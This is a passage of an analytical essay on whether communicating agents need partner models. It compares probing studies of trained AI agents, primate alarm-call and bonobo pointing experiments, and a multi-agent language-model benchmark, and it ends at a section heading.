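In the first experiment, agents that had trained with varied partners met mostly new ones in five kitchen layouts. They earned more reward than both agents without memory and recurrent agents trained with a single partner. They were also better at giving each partner the task that partner did faster. Probes then predicted the partner's speed at each task from the recurrent agents' activity. At the start of an episode, they did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but their accuracy rose as the agent spent time with its partner. It rose least for another group of recurrent agents, which had trained with varied partners but could not direct their partners' work. Probes predicted partner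 speeds less accurately from these agents than from those trained with a single partner.

Halfway through an episode, the second experiment replaced the partner with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production recovered after the change, and the agent moved its partner from mostly preparing ingredients to mostly serving. The agent's internal activity shifted towards the pattern it showed with partners that had been fast servers from the start.

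In the third, the agent could sense only its own position, its orientation and what it was holding. Its partners prepared ingredients with varying reliability, and the agent had no control over their task. Agents trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for those without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that even these "blind" agents had an internal partner model. But soup output is only indirect evidence, since an agent could do well with a simple rule, such as fetching ingredients itself whenever it came away from the pot empty-handed.

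The random-number baseline is also weak. Training with one partner didn't reward an agent for telling partners apart, yet probes could still partly read partner speeds from its activity. A fast partner fills the pot sooner, and a recurrent network keeps some trace of its observations, useful or not. A better baseline would be an untrained recurrent network given the same observations. The comparison with agents that couldn't direct their partners has a similar problem, because the two groups also had different experiences. Agents in one group chose when to watch the partner at each task, while the other group's partners switched tasks at a set point. Feeding the same recorded episodes to both networks would show how much of the difference came from training.

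The way the agent redirects its partner is still good evidence that it tracks which task the partner does faster. Mon-Williams and colleagues kept the best of five training runs for each kitchen, so their results show that a partner model can form, but not how often it does.

The researchers decoded the partner's competence, which helps predict how soon the partner will finish a task but not what it knows or believes. The game also has no message channel. The closest thing to a message is the action that sets the partner's task, but the researchers fixed its meaning and the partner always obeys, so the agents don't face a joint discovery problem. A partner model can evidently form when it is useful, but this experiment can't show whether a communication protocol requires one.

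### Probing agents that communicate

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* comes closer, because its agents have to develop a code. Each agent has a private state with three possible values, which it sees only at the first step. At every step it must act correctly on both its own state and its partner's, and it can send one of six symbols or stay silent. Messages raised accuracy on the partner's state from 33% to 91%. A probe of the receiver's recurrent network identified the partner's state 33.4% of the time before any messages arrived and 99.9% of the time after two exchanges.

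This represents a fact about the partner, but not necessarily what the partner knows. Agents in this game always know their own state, so "my partner's state is 2" and "my partner knows its state is 2" are true in the same episodes. A probe can't distinguish the two unless some partners are mistaken or uninformed about their own state.

Another result looks more like sensitivity to what a partner has learned. The agents received a copy of their own last message, which noise changed a quarter of the time. Sending a symbol slightly lowered their reward, but senders were more likely to send another message when the copy was wrong. The researchers forced errors at different steps and measured how much the next message helped.

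| Step of the error | Increase in the sender's chance of speaking next (percentage points) | Extra accuracy the next message gave the receiver (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 16.2 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

By step 3, the receiver had usually worked out the sender's state, and the last gain could easily be due to chance. The sender behaves as though it corrects a misinformed partner and leaves an informed one alone, but a learned rule based on the step number and whether the copy was wrong would produce the same figures. The probes tested whether the sender represented the symbol it had meant to send and whether the copy was wrong, so they leave open whether it also represented what the receiver had learned.

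An earlier study, *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents* (2021), analysed the messages themselves. One agent guided another to a series of goals, and its symbols depended on where the goal was from the other agent's viewpoint. The guiding agent used more of the channel for goals within its partner's field of view. This also does not show that it represented what its partner knew, since the partner's position and orientation are enough to calculate what it can see.

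### Whether the agent uses what a probe finds

A network can hold information that makes no difference to what the agent does. Labash and colleagues trained four kinds of agent on their food task. The agents saw the grid either from their own viewpoint or as a fixed map, and moved either relative to themselves or by compass direction. Only those that saw the grid from their own viewpoint and moved relative to themselves did well, taking about 93% of the food that the dominant couldn't see and avoiding about 99% of the food that it could. But in three of the four kinds, a linear probe could reliably tell whether the dominant saw the food. At least two kinds therefore held the crucial information and still performed worse. Labash and colleagues suggest that part of the difficulty was turning it into the right movements.

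The paper places its successful agents at only "level 0" of perspective taking because they needed thousands of episodes of training on the task used to test them. Children and chimpanzees pass comparable tests without such training.

Researchers have to change a representation to find out whether an agent uses it. Jiang, Gu and colleagues did this with pairs of recurrent agents in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (2026). Each agent moved around its own side of a barrier and had to reach a target within two steps of its partner reaching another. The agents learned to wait when their partner was far behind. "Hold" units were most active when an agent was near its target and its partner was still far away, and "proceed" units were most active when both were close. Removing either type drastically reduced cooperation, while removing the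 same number of random units had little effect. UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior* describes earlier work from the same laboratory, in which disrupting activity patterns shared by two interacting agents also substantially reduced their social behaviour.

This is stronger evidence than a probe alone can provide. But the hold and proceed units combine the partner's position with the agent's own, and they may also help trigger the agent's movements, so removing them could impair the agent in ways unrelated to the partner. A more precise test would change only the partner's encoded position, then check whether the agent waits for a partner that has already arrived.

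Jiang and colleagues also trained agents that could not see their partners, and these never learned to cooperate. This shows that the task requires information about the partner, much as Lewis's game requires a channel, but not what the agent has to build from it.

### How little can count as a mind model

The hidden-model reply also depends on what counts as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that for sufficiently capable agents, a model of some kind is unavoidable. Suppose an agent can pursue any goal made up of at most *n* successive sub-goals, and always succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If *P* is the probability that an action in a given situation leads to a particular outcome, an observer can estimate *P* from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

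$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The observer offers the agent a choice between two goals and sees which it pursues. Because the agent is competent, its choice indicates which goal is more achievable, and the observer can estimate the probability closely from many such choices.

A sender's environment could include a receiver with fixed habits, and *P* could be the probability that the receiver opens the left door after symbol 1. If *P* is 0.5, *n* is 51 and δ is 0.1, the estimate of *P* is off by at most about 0.11. The sender's policy would therefore contain a fairly accurate model of the receiver's behaviour, even if nobody had designed it to. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly or see only part of their environment, and to somewhat less general agents.

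These theorems don't apply directly to most of the agents that develop protocols. Those agents usually pursue one goal instead of many, and their partners change as the partners learn, whereas Richens and colleagues assume fixed probabilities. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for immediate outcomes, its choices may not reveal anything useful about the probabilities. A sender in Lewis's game is closer to that case because it gets its payoff after a single exchange.

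The theorems do show that an agent can easily qualify as having a partner model if predictions implicit in its behaviour count as one. A sender that always uses symbol 1 for a left-hand prize could be said to predict that the receiver will go left. By that standard, every sender with a working code has a partner model, even an urn. The necessity claim would then be nearly impossible to refute, because any successful protocol would count as proof of a partner model.

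The original claim, from Lőrincz and colleagues, was that agents should model each other's "intentions", by which they meant the other agent's dynamics and goals. A hidden record of a partner's speed or position doesn't meet that standard, so it can support only a weaker claim.

### Removing the representation during training

To answer the objection that agents rely on a hidden model of their partner, researchers would have to prevent that model from forming during training and see whether the agents still develop a protocol. Damaging a trained network wouldn't settle the question, because agents trained without the model might have found another way to communicate.

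*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* reports an experiment that could serve as a template for testing whether agents need partner models. The researchers trained new agents without the copy of their own messages, and these agents did not learn to react to errors in it. They still communicated almost as well. Messages raised their average accuracy by 28.3 percentage points, compared with 28.8 for agents trained with the copy. Agents in this game can therefore develop a protocol without monitoring their own messages in this way.

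A partner model would be harder to remove, because it may not depend on any single input. Researchers could train a probe alongside the agent and penalise the agent's network whenever the probe detects a chosen fact about the partner. That fact has to be separable from the code itself. For example, researchers could remove information about whether the receiver has already seen the prize, while still letting the sender represent where the prize is. They couldn't remove all trace of how the receiver will respond to symbol 1, because the sender's choice of symbols would reveal it.

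In the two-door game, some receivers would look behind the doors before the sender spoke. The penalty itself might slow learning, so a control group would face the same penalty for an irrelevant fact that is equally easy to read, such as the colour of the doors. After training, a new, more powerful probe should check that the fact is gone, since the network might have learned to store it in a form the first probe couldn't read.

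If both groups developed protocols equally often and equally fast, representing the partner's knowledge would be neither necessary nor helpful for discovery in this game. If the penalised group succeeded less often or took longer, that would support the discovery claim. If it never succeeded while the control group did, that would be evidence for the necessity claim, although the urn learners would still be a counterexample to its general form.

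The same experiment couldn't test the tailoring claim. The penalised group would be bound to fail, because a sender with no trace of whether its partner has seen the prize cannot adjust its messages to that fact. It would be better to train the sender without the penalty and then probe it for that fact, using the partners from the matched comparison, whose direction doesn't reveal whether they have seen the prize. If the probe succeeded, researchers could change the encoded fact from "has seen" to "has not seen" while the agent was running. If the sender then began telling an informed partner where the prize was, it would be using a representation of what that partner knows.

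## What wild and captive primates show

Primatologists have to rely on behaviour, because they can't retrain a chimpanzee with one representation removed from its brain, as researchers could with a network. They usually vary what an animal's companions know about a danger or some food, then record whether the animal signals more to those who don't know. This method tests the tailoring claim directly, but it provides much less evidence about how a code gets started, because most primates inherit their calls.

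### Alarm calls and their listeners

Vervets, a species of African monkey, give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. In *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls* (1980), Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler reported playing recordings of these calls to wild vervets when no predator was around. The monkeys ran into trees after a leopard call, looked up after an eagle call and looked down after a snake call. Like Eccles and colleagues, who replaced messages in their treasure game, the researchers changed the signal and left the rest of the scene alone, so the monkeys' reactions are good evidence of positive listening.

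Cheney and Seyfarth (1996), in *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates*, argue that vervets respond to what a call stands for as well as to its sound. They played one monkey's leopard call to a companion until the companion stopped reacting, then played the same caller's eagle call. The listener reacted as if an eagle had appeared. Vervets also have two calls for meeting a neighbouring group, a long trill called a "wrr" and a different-sounding "chutter". A listener that had heard too many false wrrs from one caller largely ignored that caller's chutters too. She seems to have treated the two calls as reports of the same thing. General distrust of the caller would not explain this, since false leopard calls did not discredit eagle calls.

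*Evidence for Semantic Communication in Alarm Calls of Wild Sichuan Snub-Nosed Monkeys* (Cao, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar playback experiment in China's Qinling Mountains. The species has one alarm call for birds of prey and another for dogs, people and other disturbances on the ground. Thirty males heard both calls on different days.

| Where the monkey looked first | After the aerial call | After the ground call |
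|---|---|---|
| Up | 22 | 2 |
| Towards the loudspeaker | 5 | 8 |
| Down | 3 | 20 |

The mutual-information formula gives about 0.41 bits for these counts, out of a possible 1. The loudspeaker was 10 cm above the ground for both calls, so the males that looked up weren't simply turning towards the sound. After the ground call, 19 of the 30 males moved upwards. After the aerial call, 12 moved down towards shrubs and 14 stayed where they were. Cao and colleagues are cautious about the ground call, which they describe as a general alarm because so many things set it off. Such clear predator-specific calls may also be unusual. Snowdon, looking back on the research that followed the vervet study, notes that there is good evidence of them in only a few other species.

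These experiments tested only listeners, since the callers were recordings. It is harder to find out why an animal calls, as Cheney and Seyfarth's work on baboons illustrates. They observed 2,698 approaches by a female baboon to a lower-ranking one. The higher-ranking female grunted in 23% of them, and for 15 of the 17 females, a friendly interaction was more likely after a grunt than after a silent approach. Grunts also calmed the losers of fights. If the winner had grunted afterwards, the loser reacted to a recording of the winner's scream no more strongly than if there had been no fight.

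A winner might grunt because she recognises that her victim is anxious and wants to reassure her. Alternatively, she might grunt because she is in a friendly mood and wants to handle the victim's baby, while the victim has learned from experience that grunting females seldom attack. Cheney and Seyfarth consider these explanations equally plausible. Both predict that grunts will calm the listener, but only the first requires the caller to represent another animal's state of mind.

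### Monkeys and uninformed companions

A monkey that keeps track of what others know should call more when its companions are ignorant. Cheney and Seyfarth tested this with macaque mothers. According to a popular account, Elhuyar's *We can often guess ideas or humor that someone else may have*, the mothers watched from cages as someone put out sweet food or a menacing man hid behind a screen. In some trials their young sat with them and saw it too. The researchers then released the young. *Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality* (Schel, Townsend and colleagues, 2013) reports that the mothers did not adjust their calls to what their young knew about either the food or the danger. Lack of motivation is unlikely to explain this, since a mother has strong reason to warn her young.

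Monkeys receiving a signal may not consider what the signaller knows either. In *Do rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) attribute knowledge and ignorance*, one person hid food under a cup or watched someone else hide it, while another waited outside or covered their head. The person who knew where the food was then pointed to the right cup, and the other pointed to a wrong one. None of the four monkeys showed any sign of understanding that only one of them knew. A receiver can use signals without this understanding, as long as each signal reliably goes with something that matters to the receiver.

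Results from sooty mangabeys, a monkey of West African forests, are more mixed. Quintero, Touitou and colleagues (2022), in *An Audience Effect in Sooty Mangabey Alarm Calling*, put replica vipers in front of adults in 22 trials. Monkeys previously unaware of the snake called in 21 of 27 encounters. They called more if fewer others were within ten metres and if a close associate was nearby. An earlier experiment found no evidence that callers adjusted to close associates or unaware companions, but it tested mostly juveniles, which may have lacked the experience to call appropriately.

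Quintero and colleagues also found that more monkeys came to look when the caller had called more, and they take this as a sign that callers were trying to influence ignorant groupmates. But the calls carry at least 100 metres and attract monkeys, so the extra calling could just as well have caused the extra arrivals. Two other observations count against the idea that callers were tracking what their groupmates knew. The timing of arrivals had no detectable effect on how much a monkey called, and no caller started again when a new individual turned up. A monkey might call more in a small group because more of its companions don't yet know about the viper, or because being nearly alone with it is more frightening. Quintero and colleagues acknowledge that changes in arousal could explain their results.

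### Why receivers understand more than senders

Monkeys seem to be more sophisticated listeners than callers. Cheney and Seyfarth conclude that monkeys do not give alarm calls to inform others, and that listeners learn from experience what the calls indicate. After reviewing forty years of research since the vervet study, Fischer suggests that the ability to learn what sounds mean evolved before flexible control over producing them.

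This asymmetry makes sense because callers and listeners face different tasks. A leopard call is informative as long as the caller gives it for leopards and not for eagles, and the caller gains nothing from inventing a new sound that nobody would understand. A listener's situation varies more. It may hear a call while feeding in the open or while already up a tree, from a reliable adult or from an infant that calls at anything with wings, and the best response differs each time. Natural selection can therefore favour flexible listeners even if callers remain simple. Calvano and colleagues' model also paired a simple sender with a well-informed receiver.

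The sender's part isn't completely fixed. Infant vervets give leopard calls in response to various mammals and eagle calls in response to many birds, and become more accurate with age. *Social and individual factors mediate chimpanzee vocal ontogeny* cites evidence that they improve partly by hearing adult group members call. But a vervet can learn which animals to give eagle calls for without learning which companions still need to hear one. A caller that doesn't keep track of its audience can't avoid calling to companions who have already seen the eagle, and for them the call is informative but no longer useful.

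### Chimpanzees that find a snake

In *Wild chimpanzees inform ignorant group members of danger*, Crockford, Wittig and colleagues (2012) reported the first strong sign that apes might keep track of their audience. They placed a model viper in the path of wild chimpanzees in a Ugandan forest and recorded how 33 individuals reacted. The chimpanzees were more likely to call when they were with groupmates that had not seen the snake or had not been present for earlier alarm calls. Vipers suit this test because they stay still and are mainly dangerous to animals that haven't noticed them, so there is little reason to keep calling once a companion knows about the snake.

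Schel and colleagues disagreed with this interpretation, using a scale of intentions from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. At the lowest level, an animal calls because it is afraid. At the next, it calls to change what others do, and at the one above that, to change what they know. They argued that the viper experiment did not rule out the lowest level. When the audience was ignorant, the caller had usually just discovered the snake, so the extra calls might have come from its own fright. One analysis avoided this problem by looking only at callers that already knew about the snake. These callers called more to companions that had heard an alarm but not seen the snake than to companions that had seen it. But in all of those cases, another chimpanzee was walking confidently towards the snake, and this strange behaviour could itself have alarmed the caller.

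Schel and colleagues used fishing line to move a model python in front of 13 chimpanzees. For two of the three types of alarm call, the chimpanzees called when friends arrived, looked back and forth between the snake and their audience, and stopped only when the others were safe. Schel and colleagues took this as evidence of the middle level, in which a caller wants to change what others do. Their results cannot distinguish this from the highest level, because they counted a companion as safe if it had noticed the python, but also if it was up a tree or more than ten metres away.

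Crockford, Wittig and Zuberbühler (2017), in *Vocalizing in chimpanzees is influenced by social-cognitive processes*, tried to answer the objection about strange behaviour. They first re-examined the earlier viper trials for what they call marking, in which a chimpanzee moves to where it can see both the snake and its companions, then looks from one to the other. Marking occurred in 14 of 37 trials. In trials where the researchers could time it, chimpanzees marked for an average of 55 seconds before a companion saw the snake and 15 seconds afterwards. In all 14 cases, they stopped only after a companion had seen the snake. No companion came within a metre of the snake in the 22 trials with a call or marking, but companions came that close in 6 of the 15 trials with neither.

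They then removed the audience. As a chimpanzee walked along a path, a hidden loudspeaker played either a "rest hoo", which has nothing to do with danger, or an "alert hoo", which chimpanzees give to snakes. A few metres further on, the chimpanzee came across a model viper. The apparent companion presumably knew about the snake if it had given an alert hoo, but not if it had given a rest hoo. Ten chimpanzees took part in 21 trials. After a rest hoo, the chimpanzees called more, were more likely to mark the snake's position for the unseen companion, and kept looking towards the loudspeaker. No companion was present, so they could not have been reacting to one walking strangely.

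The subject's own knowledge is still a possible explanation, because an alert hoo also warns the subject that there may be a snake ahead. A forewarned animal might be less startled and call less, whatever it thinks the other chimpanzee knows. Crockford, Wittig and Zuberbühler acknowledge that the number of calls alone fits both explanations. They rely on other measures, including slower calling after a rest hoo, when they would expect a more startled animal to call faster. This is reasonable, but the timing measures come from the smaller number of trials in which chimpanzees called. The persistent attention to the loudspeaker is more convincing, because fear of the snake alone doesn't explain it.

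Crockford, Wittig and Zuberbühler also offer a simpler interpretation. A chimpanzee might see any companion that has neither looked at the snake nor called about it as being in danger, and respond to the danger without considering what the companion knows. The chimpanzee would still have to track a relation between an absent companion and a snake, which is more than most of the monkey studies require. Whether that amounts to theory of mind depends on whether the chimpanzee represents the companion as not having seen the snake or as being at risk, and with a viper the two nearly always go together.

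### Larger groups and an unfamiliar spider

In the largest of these field experiments, Girard-Buttoz, Surbeck and colleagues (2020) showed model vipers to 52 chimpanzees and 30 bonobos from five communities (*Information transfer efficiency differs in wild chimpanzees and bonobos*). Chimpanzees that arrived late were more likely than late-arriving bonobos to have heard a call, and less likely to be startled by the snake. This was because chimpanzees called more if they had not yet heard an alarm, while bonobos called more if they had, so bonobo calls often repeated an earlier warning.

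A chimpanzee can keep its groupmates better informed by following the rule "call unless someone already has", which requires it to attend only to what it has heard itself, not to what others know. However, Girard-Buttoz and colleagues found that both species tended to take the audience's knowledge into account, and they attribute the difference between the species to motivation rather than ability. They deliberately left open what kind of cognition was involved. Their results suggest that how well information spreads through a group is a poor guide to how well its members model one another.

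Past experience could explain the calls in all the snake experiments, because an older chimpanzee may have seen companions walk towards snakes and get bitten, and may have learned to call when the same thing is about to happen. Taylor, Adue and colleagues (2024), in *The motivation to inform others*, therefore used a danger their chimpanzees could not have met in the forest, a large mechanical spider with moving legs. Nine adult males first saw it alone. The second time, four were alone again and five had at least one companion that had never seen it. A male that calls only because the spider surprises him should react less the second time, with or without company.

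| | Alone both times (4 males) | Second time in company (5 males) |
|---|---|---|
| Males that called, first time | 3 | 2 |
| Males that called, second time | 1 | 3 |
| Average time looking at the spider, first time | 21.4 s | 22.2 s |
| Average time looking at the spider, second time | 9.75 s | 18.8 s |

The effect was statistically significant for looking but not for calls. With nine animals, only a very large difference in calling could have been significant, so the result for calls is close to uninformative. Taylor and colleagues treat prolonged looking as a signal because chimpanzees follow each other's gaze. But the chimpanzees might have looked longer just because it is easier to keep watching a strange object when a companion is nearby.

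Taylor and colleagues point out two other weaknesses in the study. They could not assign the males to groups at random, so those tested alone were the ones that tended to travel alone anyway. Every companion was also ignorant of the spider, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of an ignorant audience from the effect of any audience. The spider's novelty solved the problem of past experience but removed the contrast that matters for the tailoring claim, between informed and uninformed companions.

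### Three bonobos and a hidden treat

Captive animals give researchers much more control. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco. Each sat across a table from a human partner while a second experimenter hid food under one of three cups. The bonobo always saw where the food went. In familiarisation trials the partner saw too, then uncovered the food for the bonobo to eat. The bonobos had little reason to point in these trials and seldom did.

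In the test, a barrier stood between the partner and the cups while the second experimenter hid the food. In knowledge trials the partner watched through a window in the barrier, while in ignorance trials the barrier was opaque. In both conditions, the partner then removed the barrier and spent ten seconds looking over the cups and wondering aloud where the food was, whether or not the bonobo pointed. His behaviour after the hiding therefore gave the bonobo no clue to what he knew.

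Each bonobo had 24 knowledge trials and 24 ignorance trials. The bonobos pointed more often and more quickly when the partner was ignorant. Their odds of pointing were about three and a half times as high as when the partner was knowledgeable, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 8. When they pointed, they chose the right cup far more often than expected by chance. In a control experiment, Nyota pointed more for an ignorant partner than for an empty seat, so his pointing wasn't just a failed attempt to reach the food.

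Townrow and Krupenye conclude that bonobos can represent ignorance "in some form" and communicate on that basis. They leave open whether the bonobos wanted to change what the partner knew or only what he did, a difference that need not matter to a bonobo that wants its treat.

### No expectation, or an expectation of ignorance?

Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, accept that the bonobos were trying to influence their partner but doubt that they represented his ignorance. They compare the bonobos' situation to that of a prisoner chained up in a dungeon, with the key lying outside a window. When a stranger walks past, the prisoner has no idea what the stranger knows, but bangs on the window and points at the key because it might help. Similarly, a bonobo might represent nothing about a partner behind an opaque barrier, and point because it has no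 reason to expect him to find the food.

The argument draws on a more general theory of primate cognition set out in *Do Non-human Primates Really Represent Others' Ignorance* (2019). According to this theory, a primate registers that another individual is aware of something. If the situation then changes without that individual seeing it, the primate stops registering that awareness and makes no prediction about what the other will do, not even that it will search, guess or make a mistake. Royka and Santos therefore want evidence that primates make specific predictions about ignorant agents. For example, a bonobo might expect an ignorant partner to look for information, or be surprised if he finds a treat on his first try among fifty hiding places.

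In *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye suggest that pointing might already involve predicting that the partner probably won't find the food without help. They think this fits better with other studies in which apes seemed to track false beliefs. But they agree that their experiment alone cannot rule out the alternative, and they endorse the proposed tests.

This concession matters less for the tailoring claim than for the evolution of theory of mind. Even if Royka and Santos are right, the bonobos still recognised when their partner had seen the food and pointed less in those trials. A sender that records when its partner knows something, and otherwise records nothing, can still send messages mainly to partners that need them. The hand-written table in Sclar and colleagues' game worked in much the same way. A sender would need to record ignorance separately if it had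 to predict what an uninformed partner would do next, such as ask for help or guess.

### Could reward history explain the pointing?

Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, objects that the bonobos' pointing can be explained without even a record of what the partner knew. Familiarisation taught the bonobos that they would get food without pointing, and knowledge trials looked very much like familiarisation. In ignorance trials, a bonobo that didn't point would get the food only if the partner guessed correctly, which was one time in three. Accurate pointing therefore gained a bonobo nothing in knowledge trials and up to two-thirds of a reward per trial in ignorance trials. An urn learner with one urn for each kind of barrier would learn to point more after the opaque one, without representing the partner at all.

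Townrow and Krupenye had looked for signs of learning in their original data and found none. This is evidence against the bonobos having learned the rule during the test, although data from three animals with 24 trials per condition might not reveal gradual learning. The finding doesn't rule out Tauzin's other suggestion, that the bonobos had learned from years of living with people that pointing brings food, and stopped pointing only in situations where familiarisation had taught them it was unnecessary.

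Tauzin also cites a 2020 experiment he ran with three colleagues, in which apes had to adapt their pointing without practice to show where an object was. The apes changed how they pointed but did not give more relevant information to partners that lacked it. Human infants did in a later study of the same kind, and Tauzin concludes that this ability may be unique to humans. Both studies had considerably more participants than the bonobo experiment.

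Townrow and Krupenye anticipated this comparison too. They argue that in many pointing experiments the human usually knows where the food is and all that matters is whether the ape points clearly, so apes have little reason to consider what the partner knows. Their own familiarisation gave the bonobos a reason by showing them that an informed partner would help. This explanation is plausible, but the familiarisation also gave the bonobos the reward history that Tauzin thinks explains the result. Leaving the familiarisation out, as he recommends, risks testing apes that don't understand what the partner is there for.

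Experimenters could avoid this problem by keeping the familiarisation and changing how the partner sees or misses the hiding. For instance, he might watch it in a mirror or look into a mirror that doesn't show it, provided the bonobo had not been rewarded under either arrangement before. A bonobo with only a habit tied to barriers would then have no basis for treating the two cases differently. The three explanations make different predictions about such tests.

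| Test | Bonobo represents ignorance | Bonobo has no expectation | Bonobo relies on reward history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque barrier or window, as in the experiment | Points more after the opaque barrier | Points more after the opaque barrier | Points more after the opaque barrier |
| Partner sees or misses the hiding in unfamiliar ways | Points more if he missed it | Points more if he missed it | Points equally often |
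| Ignorant partner finds the treat at once among fifty places | Is surprised | Is not surprised | Makes no specific prediction |

So far, researchers have published results from only the first of these three tests with pointing bonobos. The second matters most for the tailoring claim, because it would show whether bonobos track what their partner has seen, regardless of how they represent it. The third would settle the narrower dispute with Royka and Santos.

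### How far trained agents resemble primates

Evolution and training can both produce informative signals that the sender doesn't understand. The robots with thirty connections that evolved to light up near food, like a vervet that gives a leopard call, respond to something in their surroundings, and others benefit because the response is consistent. Warren and Call (2022), in *Inferential Communication*, describe an established model of animal communication in which evolution can favour a signal because it reduces a receiver's uncertainty, whether or not the sender controls it intentionally.

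Researchers also have similar disputes about what explains the behaviour of primates and AI agents. The bonobos might have followed a rule about barriers, just as Labash and colleagues' agent might have followed one about positions and orientations. Tauzin's objection resembles the problem with Zhu and colleagues' captioning speaker, which was not compared with one that learned from feedback alone. Researchers can also probe a network's internal activity, but this has not yet settled the dispute.

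Primates differ from the AI agents in where their signals come from. In *Utterance evolution* (2026), Crockford, Wittig and Girard-Buttoz class primates among the species considered to have more fixed, inherited vocal repertoires, even though chimpanzees and bonobos combine calls in ways that change their meaning. A young vervet is born into a group where the calls already work, so it never faces the joint discovery problem. Because every vervet inherits the same calls, it can also understand the signals it gives. The Foraging Games agents, which could not understand copies of themselves, inherited no signals. Primates therefore provide almost no evidence about the discovery claim. Pointing is closer to a learned code, but a finger aimed at a cup is much easier to interpret than an arbitrary symbol.

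Primates also differ from most trained agents in what they gain by informing others. Designers usually give cooperating agents a shared reward. A monkey that calls about a viper may gain nothing itself, but a tendency to call can still spread if it saves enough relatives that carry the same genes. Biologists call this kin selection. It could explain why a mother calls whenever her young are near, even if she doesn't track what they know. The evolved robots are one of the few artificial systems with something similar to kin selection, and deception evolved among unrelated robots that competed as individuals.

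Monkeys also differ from untrained networks in that fear makes them call. A frightened monkey calls without having been rewarded for it, and it calls more when the danger is greater or closer. This gives listeners a regular signal to learn from without first having to coordinate with the caller. Arousal may therefore have helped primate signals become useful. It also makes them harder for researchers to interpret, because a caller can be more excited when its audience doesn't know about the danger, when the audience is small, or when it has only recently discovered a snake.

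Researchers can also collect far more evidence from artificial agents than from primates. The main results on pointing come from three bonobos, and those on the unfamiliar spider from nine chimpanzees. These animals had long histories that nobody can fully reconstruct or repeat. With artificial agents, researchers can train fifty from different starting points, record every reward they receive, and pair identical copies of one agent with an informed and an ignorant partner. They could also run Royka and Santos's surprise test on any agent that predicts its partner's actions, by checking what probability it assigns to an uninformed partner choosing the right one of fifty hiding places. An agent that represents ignorance should assign about 2%, but an agent with no expectation might well do the same by spreading its predictions evenly. The test should therefore also include a partner that can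 either guess or look for more information first.

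## Language-model agents that already share a language

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human text, so two agents built on them can talk to each other from the start. If one writes "the prize is behind the left door", the other can use the message even if a different company trained it. The agents mostly avoid the joint discovery problem because people solved it long ago, which makes them a poor test of the discovery claim. They are a good test of the tailoring claim because they still have to choose what to say, to whom and when.

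Agents that share a language may still lack shared conventions, however. In Hanabi, telling a player that a card is red can also mean "play it now", but only if both players read it that way. *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (2026) tested several aids for language models playing the game, including an explicit record of what each player knows. Only agreed conventions significantly improved cooperative play, raising the score from 2.8 to 6.4 out of 25.

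### Agents that keep a crucial fact to themselves

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks for small groups of agents in a simulated home. Every task keeps agents out of some rooms and limits how many messages they can send, and 57% also restrict who can message whom. Each agent gets private facts, such as which cabinet an object belongs in, but no advice about whom to tell. Before accepting a task, the researchers tested it with all the private facts revealed to every agent, and rejected the task if the agents failed. Failures in the real test should therefore come mainly from how the agents share information.

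In one failed run, three agents had to put a picture frame on a particular kitchen cabinet. Agent 0 knew the target was cabinet 43 but couldn't enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knew the frame was in a closet, which it couldn't enter. Agent 2 could enter both rooms but knew neither fact. Agent 0 spent the first four turns looking for objects and sent no messages. In turn 5, agent 1 guessed cabinet 40 and asked agent 2 to put the frame there. Agent 2 did so in turn 10, and agent 1 then announced that everything was finished. Agent 0 named the right cabinet in turn 16, when the run was almost over.

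Juneja and colleagues correctly say that agent 0 failed to anticipate agent 1's guess. But agent 0 didn't need to anticipate it, because a fixed rule of sending its private facts in the first turn would have been enough. Success therefore wouldn't have been evidence of theory of mind. Another run required more selective communication. An agent that knew the right table could message only agent 1. It tried to tell agent 0, got an error naming the one partner it could reach, and then used its message to tell agent 1 something less important about a chest.

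The researchers examined 40 failures and classed 37 as breakdowns in tracking or sharing knowledge. Some of these classifications are debatable. In one example, an agent opened a fridge as required but never told the others. This silence could not have caused the failure by itself, because only the physical result counts towards solving a task. The same agent also wrote in a late message that it still needed to find a bottle.

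Juneja and colleagues also asked agents at the end of each run what their partners knew or believed. On the hard half of the benchmark, the seven models answered 45% of these questions correctly on average, but none solved any task in all three attempts. The researchers conclude that models can often state what partners know without being able to use that information reliably. Results for the four models with complete runs are less clear.

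| Model | Standard tasks solved | Standard belief questions right | Hard tasks solved | Hard belief questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the standard tasks, only o3 was better at answering belief questions than at solving tasks. The large gap on the hard tasks is probably partly due to how the researchers produced them. An AI agent wrote new tasks from examples, and models had failed 80% of the examples for the standard set and 90% for the hard set. This method favours tasks that are difficult to complete, but not necessarily ones with difficult belief questions, and models answered those questions correctly more often on the hard set. Solving a task also takes more work than answering a belief question, because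 it requires many correct actions rather than one answer.

To find out whether agents have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it, researchers would also have to question them before they choose a message. An agent that has just told its partner about cabinet 43 can easily say that the partner knows about it.

### Telling a model to consider its partner's beliefs

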